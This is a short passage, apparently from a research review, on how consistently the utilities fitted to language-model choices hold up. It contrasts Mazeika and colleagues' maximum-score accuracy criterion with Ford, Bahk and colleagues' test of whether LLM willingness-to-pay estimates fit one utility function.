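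Accuracy on held-out choices could also be high even if the sizes of the differences between utilities were badly wrong, because Mazeika and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the fitted utilities put the more frequently chosen outcome first. This is the criterion of maximum score.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested the sizes of utility differences in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, but in a different setting, where a language model estimates what a person would pay for things. If the model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that $10 would make her indifferent to swapping the lamp for the clock. If it gives $4, no single set of utilities can reproduce all three numbers. Ford and colleagues measured how far such judgments were from the best-fitting consistent utilities, and concluded that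 a single utility function cannot faithfully summarise them.
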